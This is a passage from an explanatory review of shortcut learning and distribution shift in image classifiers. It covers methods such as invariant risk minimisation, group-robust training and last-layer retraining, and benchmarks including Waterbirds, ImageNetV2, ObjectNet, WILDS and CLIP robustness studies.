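If Φ keeps colour, no single w can meet this condition. A red digit has the label "5 to 9" 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, so the best w differs. If Φ keeps only shape, the same w is best in both. A representation that discards all information about the input also meets the condition, but it predicts badly, so the loss term excludes it.

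This problem is hard to solve exactly because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. The practical version multiplies the network's output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty:

minimise the sum over environments of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²

The penalty is zero when neither stretching nor shrinking the outputs would reduce the loss in either environment. If the network uses colour alone and outputs log-odds, the best value for the pooled data is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. The best value is 2.20 for the 90% environment and 1.39 for the 80% environment, so stretching the outputs would reduce the loss in the 90% environment, shrinking them would reduce it in the 80% environment, and the penalty is above zero in both. If the network uses shape alone, the best value is ln 3, or 1.10, in both environments, and the penalty is zero.

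The network trained this way scored 70.8% on the training sets and 66.9% on the test set, about 17 points lower than the other network in training but about 50 points higher on the test. Anyone choosing between the two by in-distribution accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the test set.

The proof behind IRM covers only linear models. For these, Arjovsky and colleagues showed that invariance across the training environments extends to new ones if the number of training environments grows with the size of the representation. They had no such proof for neural networks, though two environments were enough in this experiment. The environments must also differ in the right way, so splitting one dataset at random does not help.

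Later results were less encouraging. According to *Fishr* (2021), IRM's original settings came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight λ of about 91,257. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tested variants of Colored MNIST and found that IRM's practical objective could fail, most visibly when colour was the stable feature and shape the changing one. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to a scheme with two colours per label. In one version, the colours appeared in a 60:40 ratio in one environment and 40:60 in the other, and IRM did no better than ordinary training, while a greyscale network performed well. If someone already knows that colour is the problem, removing it is simpler and works better than IRM.

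### Birds on the wrong background

The cue is harder to delete when it is the background of a photograph. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for this case. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In training, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

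Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% on new images, weighted to match the training mix, but only 60.0% on the worst group, waterbirds on land. That group makes up 1.2% of the training mix, so getting 40% of it wrong lowers the average by only half a point. Breaking down the training scores by group would not have revealed the problem, because the network classified every training image correctly. It had fitted the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

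Sagawa and colleagues then replaced the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over all networks, the largest of the groups' average losses

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group-robust training for short, keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss. The larger a group's weight, the more it influences each update to the network. Someone has to label the background of every training image, but the finished network does not need that label.

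The new objective did little on its own, because a network large enough to fit every training image already has almost no loss in any group, which satisfies both objectives. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds and stayed at 41.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. To improve these results, the researchers had to prevent a perfect fit, for example with a strong penalty on large weights. With that penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 84.6% under group-robust training and fell to 21.3% under ordinary training. Ordinary training did worse because a network that cannot fit every image has to make errors somewhere, and the average loss is lowest when the errors fall on the rare groups.

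Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods after tuning each one and included a simpler remedy that samples every group equally often. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond or dark hair) | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
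| MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another?) | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

The cues in the last two datasets arose through ordinary data collection, without anyone planting them. CelebA contains few blond men, so a person's sex predicts hair colour. The crowd workers who wrote sentences for MultiNLI tended to use words like "never" and "nothing" when asked for a contradiction. These datasets can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose them for having a known cue.

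The group labels need not be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. In the bird experiment, tuning depended on a validation set in which each type of bird appeared equally often on each background. The researchers could make this set only because they were building the images themselves, and they warn that tuning would be noisier without a balanced set.

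### Learned, but outweighed

A network that mislabels a gull in a forest may not have learned what gulls look like, or it may have learned this but given more weight to the trees. To tell these explanations apart, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often bird and background matched. They tested each network on the usual images and on images of birds against plain grey.

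| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, usual images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The middle column shows cause and effect very clearly. But the experimenter sets the size of the failure by choosing the matching rate, so none of these numbers estimates how badly a bird classifier would do on real photographs. The right-hand column hardly changes, and even the network trained without any waterbirds on land could recognise one once the trees were removed.

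Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the trained network's last layer, which weighs the features and produces the label, on a small set of images where bird and background were uncorrelated. This matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks with a fraction of the computation. Again, someone who knows that the background is the problem has to supply the balanced images.

These networks had an advantage because they had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. There is also well-known evidence for the other explanation. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment from the previous section, in which networks labelled pairs of a digit and a photograph by the digit alone.

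They also made a numerical dataset with 50 features and measured each feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. The simplest feature needed one piece but was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so it allowed at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 needed four pieces and was always right. Networks relied on the simplest feature anyway. This shortcut also reduces accuracy in-distribution, but an engineer looking at a score of 95% could not tell from it that 100% was possible.

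Shah and colleagues conjectured that their findings extend to other data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

Kirichenko and colleagues went back to these paired images, using networks with no earlier training on photographs. The top half was always a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top half always matched the label in training, every network scored 0% on its worst group, as expected from the earlier work. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal features. It could still identify the bottom half for digits and clothing, but not reliably for cars and trucks, where the two halves differ most in difficulty. When the top half matched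 the label only 99% of the time, the classifier could identify the bottom half almost perfectly in all three cases.

So retraining could recover the feature when one example in a hundred was an exception, but not when there were no exceptions. This matters for the smiley icon because portraits contain no exceptions to the curve rule. It also suggests a limit to last-layer retraining, as does other work. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer, and that retraining a classifier on features from all the layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

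### The same remedies without the extra information

Unlike ordinary training, each of these methods uses separate environments, background labels, or a balanced set of images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the inventors of IRM, compared methods of this general type under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their testbed, DomainBed, includes nine algorithms, three ways of choosing the settings, and seven datasets that each contain several sources of data. The aim was to do well on a source absent from training. Carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the state of the art on all seven datasets.

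How well these methods work depends heavily on how their settings are chosen, such as the penalty weight in IRM. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) explains why it is misleading to choose the settings that do best on examples held out from the training sources. Those examples contain the same spurious correlation, so versions of a network that score well on them often score badly on the new source. On Colored MNIST, this procedure would select the colour rule every time. Choosing by performance on the new source works better, but it uses information that nobody has before deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a procedure for choosing its settings is incomplete.

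The gains on Waterbirds, where the extra information names the cue, still stand, but their result suggests that this information accounts for much of the benefit. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) supports this with a later comparison in which every network was trained from scratch and all settings were chosen by in-distribution accuracy, without group labels. Ordinary training reached 32.2% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. Two methods that try to guess the hard examples from a first network's errors reached 28.9% and 32.9%. Last-layer retraining, which without group labels could balance only the two kinds of bird and not the backgrounds, reached 31.6%. These scores are lower than the earlier ones partly because the networks were not pretrained on ImageNet, so the scores are comparable only with one another.

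Li and colleagues' own method did much better under the same restrictions. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of the label given the picture. A generative classifier learns the probability of the picture given each label, then uses Bayes' rule to find the label. For images they used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a bird, they add noise to the photograph and have the network remove it twice, once given the label "waterbird" and once given "landbird". They repeat this with different noise and choose the label with the smaller average error. This should help because an ordinary classifier can stop improving once it can predict most of the labels from the background, whereas a network that has to reconstruct the whole picture must model the bird as well.

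| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides, new hospital) | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images, later period) | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The number before each slash is in-distribution accuracy, and the number after it is accuracy on the worst group or the new source. The generative classifiers scored highest on the second measure in all five cases, a strong result for a method given no information about the cues. But they lost almost 11 points of in-distribution accuracy on CivilComments, and they beat last-layer retraining by only half a point on CelebA. They also need many passes through the network for each possible label to classify an image.

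Generative classifiers cannot fix some shifts even in principle. A perfect generative model of the pooled Colored MNIST training sets would rely on colour, because Bayes' rule gives more weight to stronger evidence and colour predicts the label better than digit shape in those sets. Waterbirds is a more favourable case because the bird always agrees with the label, while the background agrees 95% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers have an inductive bias towards features that agree with the label as consistently as possible. That bias would favour the wrong feature when the intended one agrees with the label less consistently than the misleading cue.

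### When a stronger cue helps

Most of this work assumes that weakening the correlation in the training data makes the intended rule easier to learn. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a setting where weakening it makes the rule harder to learn. Their networks received five whole numbers between 0 and 19 and had to classify the sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to classify the largest number instead. To pass, a trained network had to answer all 2,048 questions correctly in a set where the shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

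With a small two-layer Transformer, none of 30 training runs succeeded when the shortcut agreed with the label half the time. At 70% agreement 13 runs succeeded, and at 90% agreement 23 did. For single-layer Transformers with one attention head (the component that combines information from different positions), the number of successful runs instead fell from 10 to 2 to none as agreement rose. Many of these single-layer networks kept relying on the shortcut throughout training.

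Chou and Hoang propose shortcut saturation as the explanation. When the shortcut agrees with the correct label in 90% of examples, a network soon uses it to get most examples right. Those examples then have almost no loss and produce almost no further adjustment, while the exceptions keep producing large adjustments. By the end of training, the exceptions influenced the network about 9 to 17 times as strongly as the majority did. A network can respond by reorganising around the real rule only if it has enough capacity. In a version with three possible labels, a shortcut that was right less often than chance helped about as much as one that was right more often, so the imbalance seems to matter in either direction.

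Chou and Hoang acknowledge that the measurements of this mechanism are correlational, and there are other reasons not to start unbalancing datasets. The "capable" networks have two layers and are tiny by current standards. A run counted as a success if it reached a perfect score at any check during training, and under a stronger restraint on the weights, 15 of 21 successful runs later relapsed. At 50% agreement the shortcut carries no information, so the failures there look more like a failure to learn odd and even sums than like reliance on a cue. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy falls as the matching rate rises, which is the usual pattern. Still, the result is a warning that balancing the data can remove a signal that some networks need.

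### Removing some of the cues

Real data can contain several misleading features, and engineers will know about only some of them. They can edit a known cue so that it no longer predicts the label, for example by giving every bird a randomly chosen background. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out what happens in a linear model when the edits cover only some of the misleading features.

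In the version of the model with noisy data, every feature has a strength of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of training examples in which it agrees with the label. The classifier gets an example right when the features that point to the right label have a greater total strength than those that point to the wrong one, with any edited cue left out of both totals.

As an invented example, suppose the intended feature points to the right label in 85% of training images, the background in 90% and a watermark in 80%. Their strengths are then 1.73, 2.20 and 1.39. The totals below are for new images in which the intended feature points to the right label.

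| Which cues mislead | No edits | Watermark edited | Background edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.32 | 3.93 | 3.12 |
| Background only | 0.92 | −0.46 | 3.12 |
| Watermark only | 2.55 | 3.93 | 0.35 |
| Both | −1.85 | −0.46 | 0.35 |

After the watermark is edited out, the classifier fails on a group it used to get right, the one where only the background is misleading. In that group, the watermark had helped the intended feature outweigh the background. Researchers had already seen this pattern in experiments and named it the Whac-a-Mole effect. The worst total still improves, from −1.85 to −0.46, and Alavi proves that in this model, covering another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy. Editing the background alone is enough to get all four groups right, because the intended feature is stronger than the watermark.

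An automatic tool that replaces backgrounds will sometimes damage the bird, and if the checking program accepts the result, the image has a false label. In the model, some group fails if the share of accepted edits with this error exceeds a limit. In the example, that limit is about 7% when only the background is covered and 50% when both cues are. With noise-free data, the limit is zero. In one simulation, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, although a penalty on large weights restored some tolerance.

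Alavi reports that deep networks showed the predicted pattern of gains and losses on images with known cues. On Waterbirds and a similar dataset called UrbanCars, a procedure built on the theory beat methods that use group labels, provided it could use a library of exact edits made for those benchmarks. When it had to generate its own edits, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the exact ones, so knowing precisely how the researchers planted the cue again helped a lot.

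Group-robust training has a similar gap. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, studied what happens when a group in the population is left off the list. They proved that for at least one omitted group, either ordinary training was already as good as group-robust training on the remaining groups, or some solution of the group-robust objective does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. The proof does not show that most omitted groups are harmed.

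Their own method needs no group labels. It gives extra weight to examples where the trained network assigned a low probability to the correct label, and makes a small correction to the outputs. It had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets under those conditions. On two sets of hospital records, it beat ordinary training by 0.9 and 6.1 points.

Methods like this one can find a group only if some of its members are in the data. Waterbirds has 240 exceptions to learn from, but a portrait collection contains no smiley icons. Even when such examples are present, the shortcut can be hard to identify. Alavi notes that this is impossible in general without outside information, because two accounts of how the data arose can predict exactly the same training examples but differ on which feature will stay reliable. For example, a set of red and green digits is not enough to determine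 whether the task is about shape or colour. In some variants of Colored MNIST, colour is the stable feature, so a network that follows colour has learned the right rule.

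## Measurements of image classifiers on newly collected pictures and drawings

Researchers can measure how much accuracy classifiers lose on real pictures by collecting and labeling pictures that trained classifiers, often ones that other people published, have never processed. They compare each classifier's score on these pictures with its original score, without retraining it. Experiments with planted cues, such as Waterbirds, can't measure this loss. If researchers run many classifiers on both tests, they can also check whether the best ones on the first test are still the best on the second.

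Most of this work uses ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "banana". Its training set has about 1.28 million photographs and its standard test set has 50,000. Accuracy here means the share of pictures for which the classifier's first choice is right.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second ImageNet test set by repeating the steps that had produced the first. They took pictures uploaded to the same photo site, Flickr, at around the same time as the originals. They hired workers through the same online marketplace and gave them closely matching instructions. The final set had 10,000 pictures, ten per class. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes.

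| Test | Classifier | Original score | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 (2014) | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 (2016) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best of those tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

Chance can't explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 pictures the margin of error is about one percentage point. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had overfitted to the test itself. They had been comparing classifiers on the same pictures for almost ten years and keeping whatever scored well. In that case, the newest classifiers should have gained least on the new pictures, but they gained slightly more. The scores lie close to the line

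new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

so each extra point on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues note that this does not exclude a form of overfitting that inflates every classifier's score equally. Their leading explanation is a distribution shift, despite all their efforts to avoid one.

A further experiment showed that a small change in the test pictures can lower a classifier's accuracy. At least ten workers had judged whether each candidate picture belonged to its class, and the researchers recorded the fraction who said it did. They then built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures.

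| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers accepting | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 |
| Accepted by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 |
| The ten most accepted in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

The 14-point spread is about as large as the gap between the best and worst neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet and a few networks built to match it. The headline result comes from the matched set, but the matching relies on noisy estimates from about ten workers per picture. If the new pool contained more doubtful pictures than the old one, some of them will have reached the required share by luck, making the matched set harder than it appears. The drop is real for those 10,000 pictures, but it only roughly measures how much accuracy is lost on new pictures from "the same" source.

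Recht and colleagues could not say what made the new pictures harder, but they suggested small objects, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible causes. On CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, which suggests that the difficulty is specific to the trained classifiers. Researchers cannot tell from a lower score which feature a classifier relied on, and in ordinary photographs many features change at once.

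### Chairs on their sides

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) partly separates those features. The researchers paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, and gave each person randomly chosen instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and what angle to photograph it from. ImageNet mostly shows chairs upright, in rooms, from the front or side, while ObjectNet includes chairs lying on a bed or seen from above. In other respects ObjectNet's 50,000 pictures are easier than ImageNet's, because the objects are mostly centred and nothing blocks the view.

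ObjectNet shares 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet. On those classes, classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Classifiers that scored higher on ImageNet also scored higher on ObjectNet, but the gap stayed large. Since the instructions for each picture were random and recorded, researchers can compare accuracy on, for example, upright and overturned chairs. Barbu and colleagues report that randomising each of the three properties lowered accuracy.

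Part of the drop comes from other objects in the pictures. A photograph of a banana in someone's kitchen contains many other things, and a classifier that has to give one answer may name one of them. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) repeated the test after cropping each picture to the object. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 percentage points higher than in the published results, and 20 to 30 points higher than when the same code ran on the full pictures. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Even after cropping, the classifiers did much worse than on ImageNet.

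To guard against misuse, ObjectNet's makers also released no training set, forbade anyone to adjust a model on the pictures, and put a one-pixel red border around each picture so that people could find copies in other datasets.

### Hospitals, wheat fields and satellites

Neither of those tests corresponds to a particular use of a classifier. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to assemble ten datasets, each with a shift that users face in practice. Five are shown below, with the score of ordinary training in each setting.

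| Task | Shift | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumour tissue on slides | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Identify a genetic change from pictures of cells | New laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Find wheat heads in field photographs | New places and dates | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Identify land use from satellite pictures | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |

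The scores are accuracies except for the animals, where the measure gives rare and common species equal weight.

For three of these datasets (cells, wheat and satellites), the in-distribution column gives the score of a second classifier, which Koh and colleagues trained on a mixture that included data from the new source. They tested both classifiers on the new source, because comparing scores on different sources would mix the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the pictures. The first wheat classifier, for example, trained mainly on European fields and was tested on fields elsewhere, including North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder for any classifier to find. Since both wheat classifiers were tested on the same pictures, the second one's lead of 13.7 points comes from the difference in training data.

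These figures don't show how often a real shift reduces performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They left out other shifts they had examined that caused no appreciable drop, including one in recognising objects from cars in different places. Two remedies from the previous section did little here. IRM scored lower than ordinary training on all four picture datasets in the table where they tried it. Group-robust training helped on only one of the ten datasets, a set of online comments, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70%.

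### Accuracy on the line

The regular pattern in the rebuilt ImageNet test turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on a held-out test against its accuracy on shifted data. On most of the shifts they tried, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The fit is best after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that going from 98% to 99% is a larger step than going from 50% to 51%. In-distribution accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in the new scores for 219 ImageNet models on the rebuilt test, and 98.4% for 162 models on the satellite pictures.

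Older methods, such as comparing each picture with its nearest neighbours in the training set, fell on the same line as neural networks. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it.

The line usually lies well below the one that would mark equal accuracy on the two tests. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues could not have predicted this, since it describes only the worst case.

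Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill s, and a classifier is right with probability Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

A new test set changes μ and σ but not a classifier's skill s. Its transformed accuracies on the old and new sets are therefore both linear functions of s, and the points for different classifiers fall on a line. For example, if σ is 1 in both sets and μ rises from 0 to 0.5, a classifier with skill 1 drops from 76% to 64% accuracy, and one with skill 2 drops from 92% to 86%. The classifiers stay in the same order, and the better one loses less accuracy.

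That model assumes that a picture that is hard for one classifier is hard for all of them. Shortcut rules break this assumption, because a cow on sand is hard for a classifier that relies on the background and easy for one that relies on the animal. Miller and colleagues proved a related result for a model in which the shift moves the data in a random direction in a space with many dimensions. A linear classifier then stays close to the line as long as the direction does not depend on the classifier. If someone picks the direction knowing how the classifiers work, the relationship can break down. Yudkowsky chose the smiley icon this way, by thinking about which rule a smile classifier might have learned.

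Researchers also have to measure the line separately for each shift. They need labelled pictures from the new source to find its slope and height, so the line for the rebuilt ImageNet test cannot be used to estimate accuracy on ObjectNet, and neither line can be used for a kind of picture that nobody has collected. Some methods estimate accuracy without labels, but they still need the new pictures.

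### Where the line breaks

For the tumour slides, Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at a new one. Models that were right on about 95% of slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. A hospital that chooses among these models by held-out score is therefore choosing close to randomly.

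On CIFAR-10 pictures with ordinary random noise added, in-distribution accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy pictures. The figure was 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures, with neighbouring pixels varying together. This matches a prediction of their theory, though they say the theory does not explain why fog, for instance, gives a close linear relationship between the two accuracies and ordinary noise does not.

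Sometimes the line slopes downwards, as in Colored MNIST, where the network with the better training score did worse on the test. The experimenters built that reversal into the data, but Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the same pattern in real-world data. They point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best in-distribution scores will miss it, because they discard the models that would have done best under the shift. A survey of normally trained and tuned models could therefore make the upward line look more universal than it is.

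*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) links the problem to noisy data. Colored MNIST fits this pattern because its reversal depends on incorrect labels.

These exceptions make the line less reassuring. It has held for many shifts that come from collecting similar pictures again, but it has failed for a new hospital, where errors might harm someone. A held-out score can't show in advance whether the line will hold for a given shift.

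### CLIP

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a family of models that lay far above the ImageNet line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned pictures collected from the internet. It was trained to match each picture with its own caption rather than another picture's. To classify a picture, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and the class whose text matches the picture best is the prediction. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP has not trained on the test's labelled examples.

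*Effective robustness* is the difference between a model's accuracy under a shift and the accuracy that the line predicts. Zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75% on seven test sets of natural shifts, which included the rebuilt ImageNet test, ObjectNet and two sets of drawings and other non-photographic pictures.

Radford and colleagues then fitted a new last layer to CLIP using the ImageNet training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, an improvement that had taken the field about three years. Average accuracy under the seven shifts fell slightly, which a developer looking only at the ImageNet score would have missed. Accuracy rose on the rebuilt ImageNet test but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and by 4.7 on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings, cartoons and toys. Most of what CLIP gained from ImageNet's examples therefore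 applied only to pictures collected in the same way.

There were two main explanations for CLIP's robustness. One was that it had learned better, perhaps because a caption gives more information about a picture than a single label does, or because it had not been fitted to one narrow dataset. The other was that its training data from the web already included sketches and cartoons, so these were not out of distribution for CLIP.

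The same 2021 paper gives weak evidence for the second explanation. CLIP got only 88% of handwritten digits right, fewer than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels. The researchers searched its training data and found almost nothing that looked like those digits, although the data included plenty of printed text, which CLIP handled well. They wrote that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem" of brittle generalisation.

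Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the role of captions by training some models on a set of ImageNet pictures with captions and others on the same pictures with ordinary labels. Both kinds followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argued, by contrast, that captions do help and that comparisons are difficult because CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in its data, training objective and labels all at once. Because Fang and colleagues held the pictures fixed, their comparison is good evidence that captions alone did not produce CLIP's advantage, though it does not show which features of the web pictures did.

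### Retraining on photographs only

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested the second explanation by removing the drawings and training again. They started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, which held about 200 million after duplicates were removed. One of them sorted 19,000 of these by hand into photographs, "renditions" (sketches, paintings, graphics and other pictures with flat or simplified textures) and unclear cases. They trained classifiers on most of the labels and used the classifiers to sort the remaining pictures.

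At least 16 million of the pictures, or 8%, were renditions, and a less strict estimate was 14%. The corresponding figures for ImageNet's training set are 0.4% and 1.2%. This explains why CLIP still did well in 2023 after some of the same researchers removed every picture that closely resembled one in the test sets. That result had seemed to show that CLIP's success did not depend on training on similar pictures, but at least 11 million other renditions were still in the data, so a network that had never received a particular sketch of a dog may have received thousands of others.

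The researchers then trained small CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million pictures each. The last column shows results on test sets from which they had removed photographs and unclear cases.

| Training pictures | Photograph tests | Rendition tests | Cleaned rendition tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of the photographs replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
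| Random web pictures | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

The three models are almost equally accurate on photographs, but accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests is less than half as high without renditions in training. The second row is the most informative because only the replaced pictures differ. Adding more photographs did not narrow the gap. As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures, the photograph-only model still scored about 0.4 times as high as its web-trained counterpart on most rendition tests.

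On photographs, however, the photograph-only CLIP had as much effective robustness as the one trained on the full web mixture. This was true on the rebuilt ImageNet test, ObjectNet and a set of difficult photographs. Drawings in the training data therefore explain most of CLIP's success with drawings, but not its success with odd angles and new backgrounds. That success more likely comes from the variety of web photographs, given what Fang and colleagues found about captions.

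Some learning carried over from photographs to renditions. The score of 17.8% is well above the 0.5% or less that guessing would achieve on these tests, and models that began with many photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score. The true figure may be somewhat lower than 17.8%, because the sorting aimed for 98% precision, which would leave about a million pictures in the photograph set that are not clearly photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did not balance the kinds of object in the two sets, so some of the gap may come from objects that people draw often and photograph rarely. They expect the result to hold for larger models and datasets, but they are extrapolating from its stability across the sizes they tried.

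### What counts as a right answer for a drawing

These results are the closest large-scale evidence on whether a system trained on photographs can handle an icon, but their measure of success does not fit the smiley example. In a rendition test, the right answer for a cartoon dog is "dog", whereas a program that measures happiness should reject a cartoon smile. For such a program, the photograph-only model's ability to recognise some drawings is the start of the failure Yudkowsky described. A model trained on the whole web would probably be more likely to accept the icon, because people write "smiling face" under smileys.

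ImageNet followed the stricter convention. Workers choosing its pictures had instructions to avoid drawings and paintings, so a cartoon banana did not count as a banana, though it does in the later rendition tests. Neither convention is wrong, and the people who captioned drawings in the web data chose between them without meaning to. The tests also cover objects rather than expressions, so they don't measure how a smile classifier would label a drawing.

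Researchers still use the same test sets for newer models, which combine a picture network with a language model. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses the rebuilt ImageNet test, a set of sketches, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that standard ImageNet classifiers often misclassify. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia and MaungMaung (2026) tested CLIP and the newer BLIP2 and SigLIP2 on ImageNet-A and on pictures with misleading words in them. They found that versions of CLIP made robust in one respect can be more vulnerable to such natural difficulties. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that models with strong scores on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts, screenshots or unusual viewpoints. It adds that most benchmarks use the same sort of pictures as the training data and rarely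 vary the wording of the question.

The gaps measured between 2019 and 2024 apply to the models of those years and are not estimates for the leading models of 2026. The size of the current gap is uncertain, and for many models it is unclear what to measure. A sketch test is out-of-distribution only for a model that has trained on few sketches, and outsiders cannot check this when a developer keeps the training data private. A high score may then mean either that the model can handle unfamiliar pictures or that it trained on similar ones.

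## Tests of smile and expression recognition on unfamiliar faces

Tests of systems that recognise facial expressions give more direct evidence about a smile classifier than tests on chairs and bananas do. Researchers have tested these systems on many collections of faces. Most of the systems sort each face into one of seven classes: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. Happiness is the class closest to "smile".

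### From one collection of faces to another

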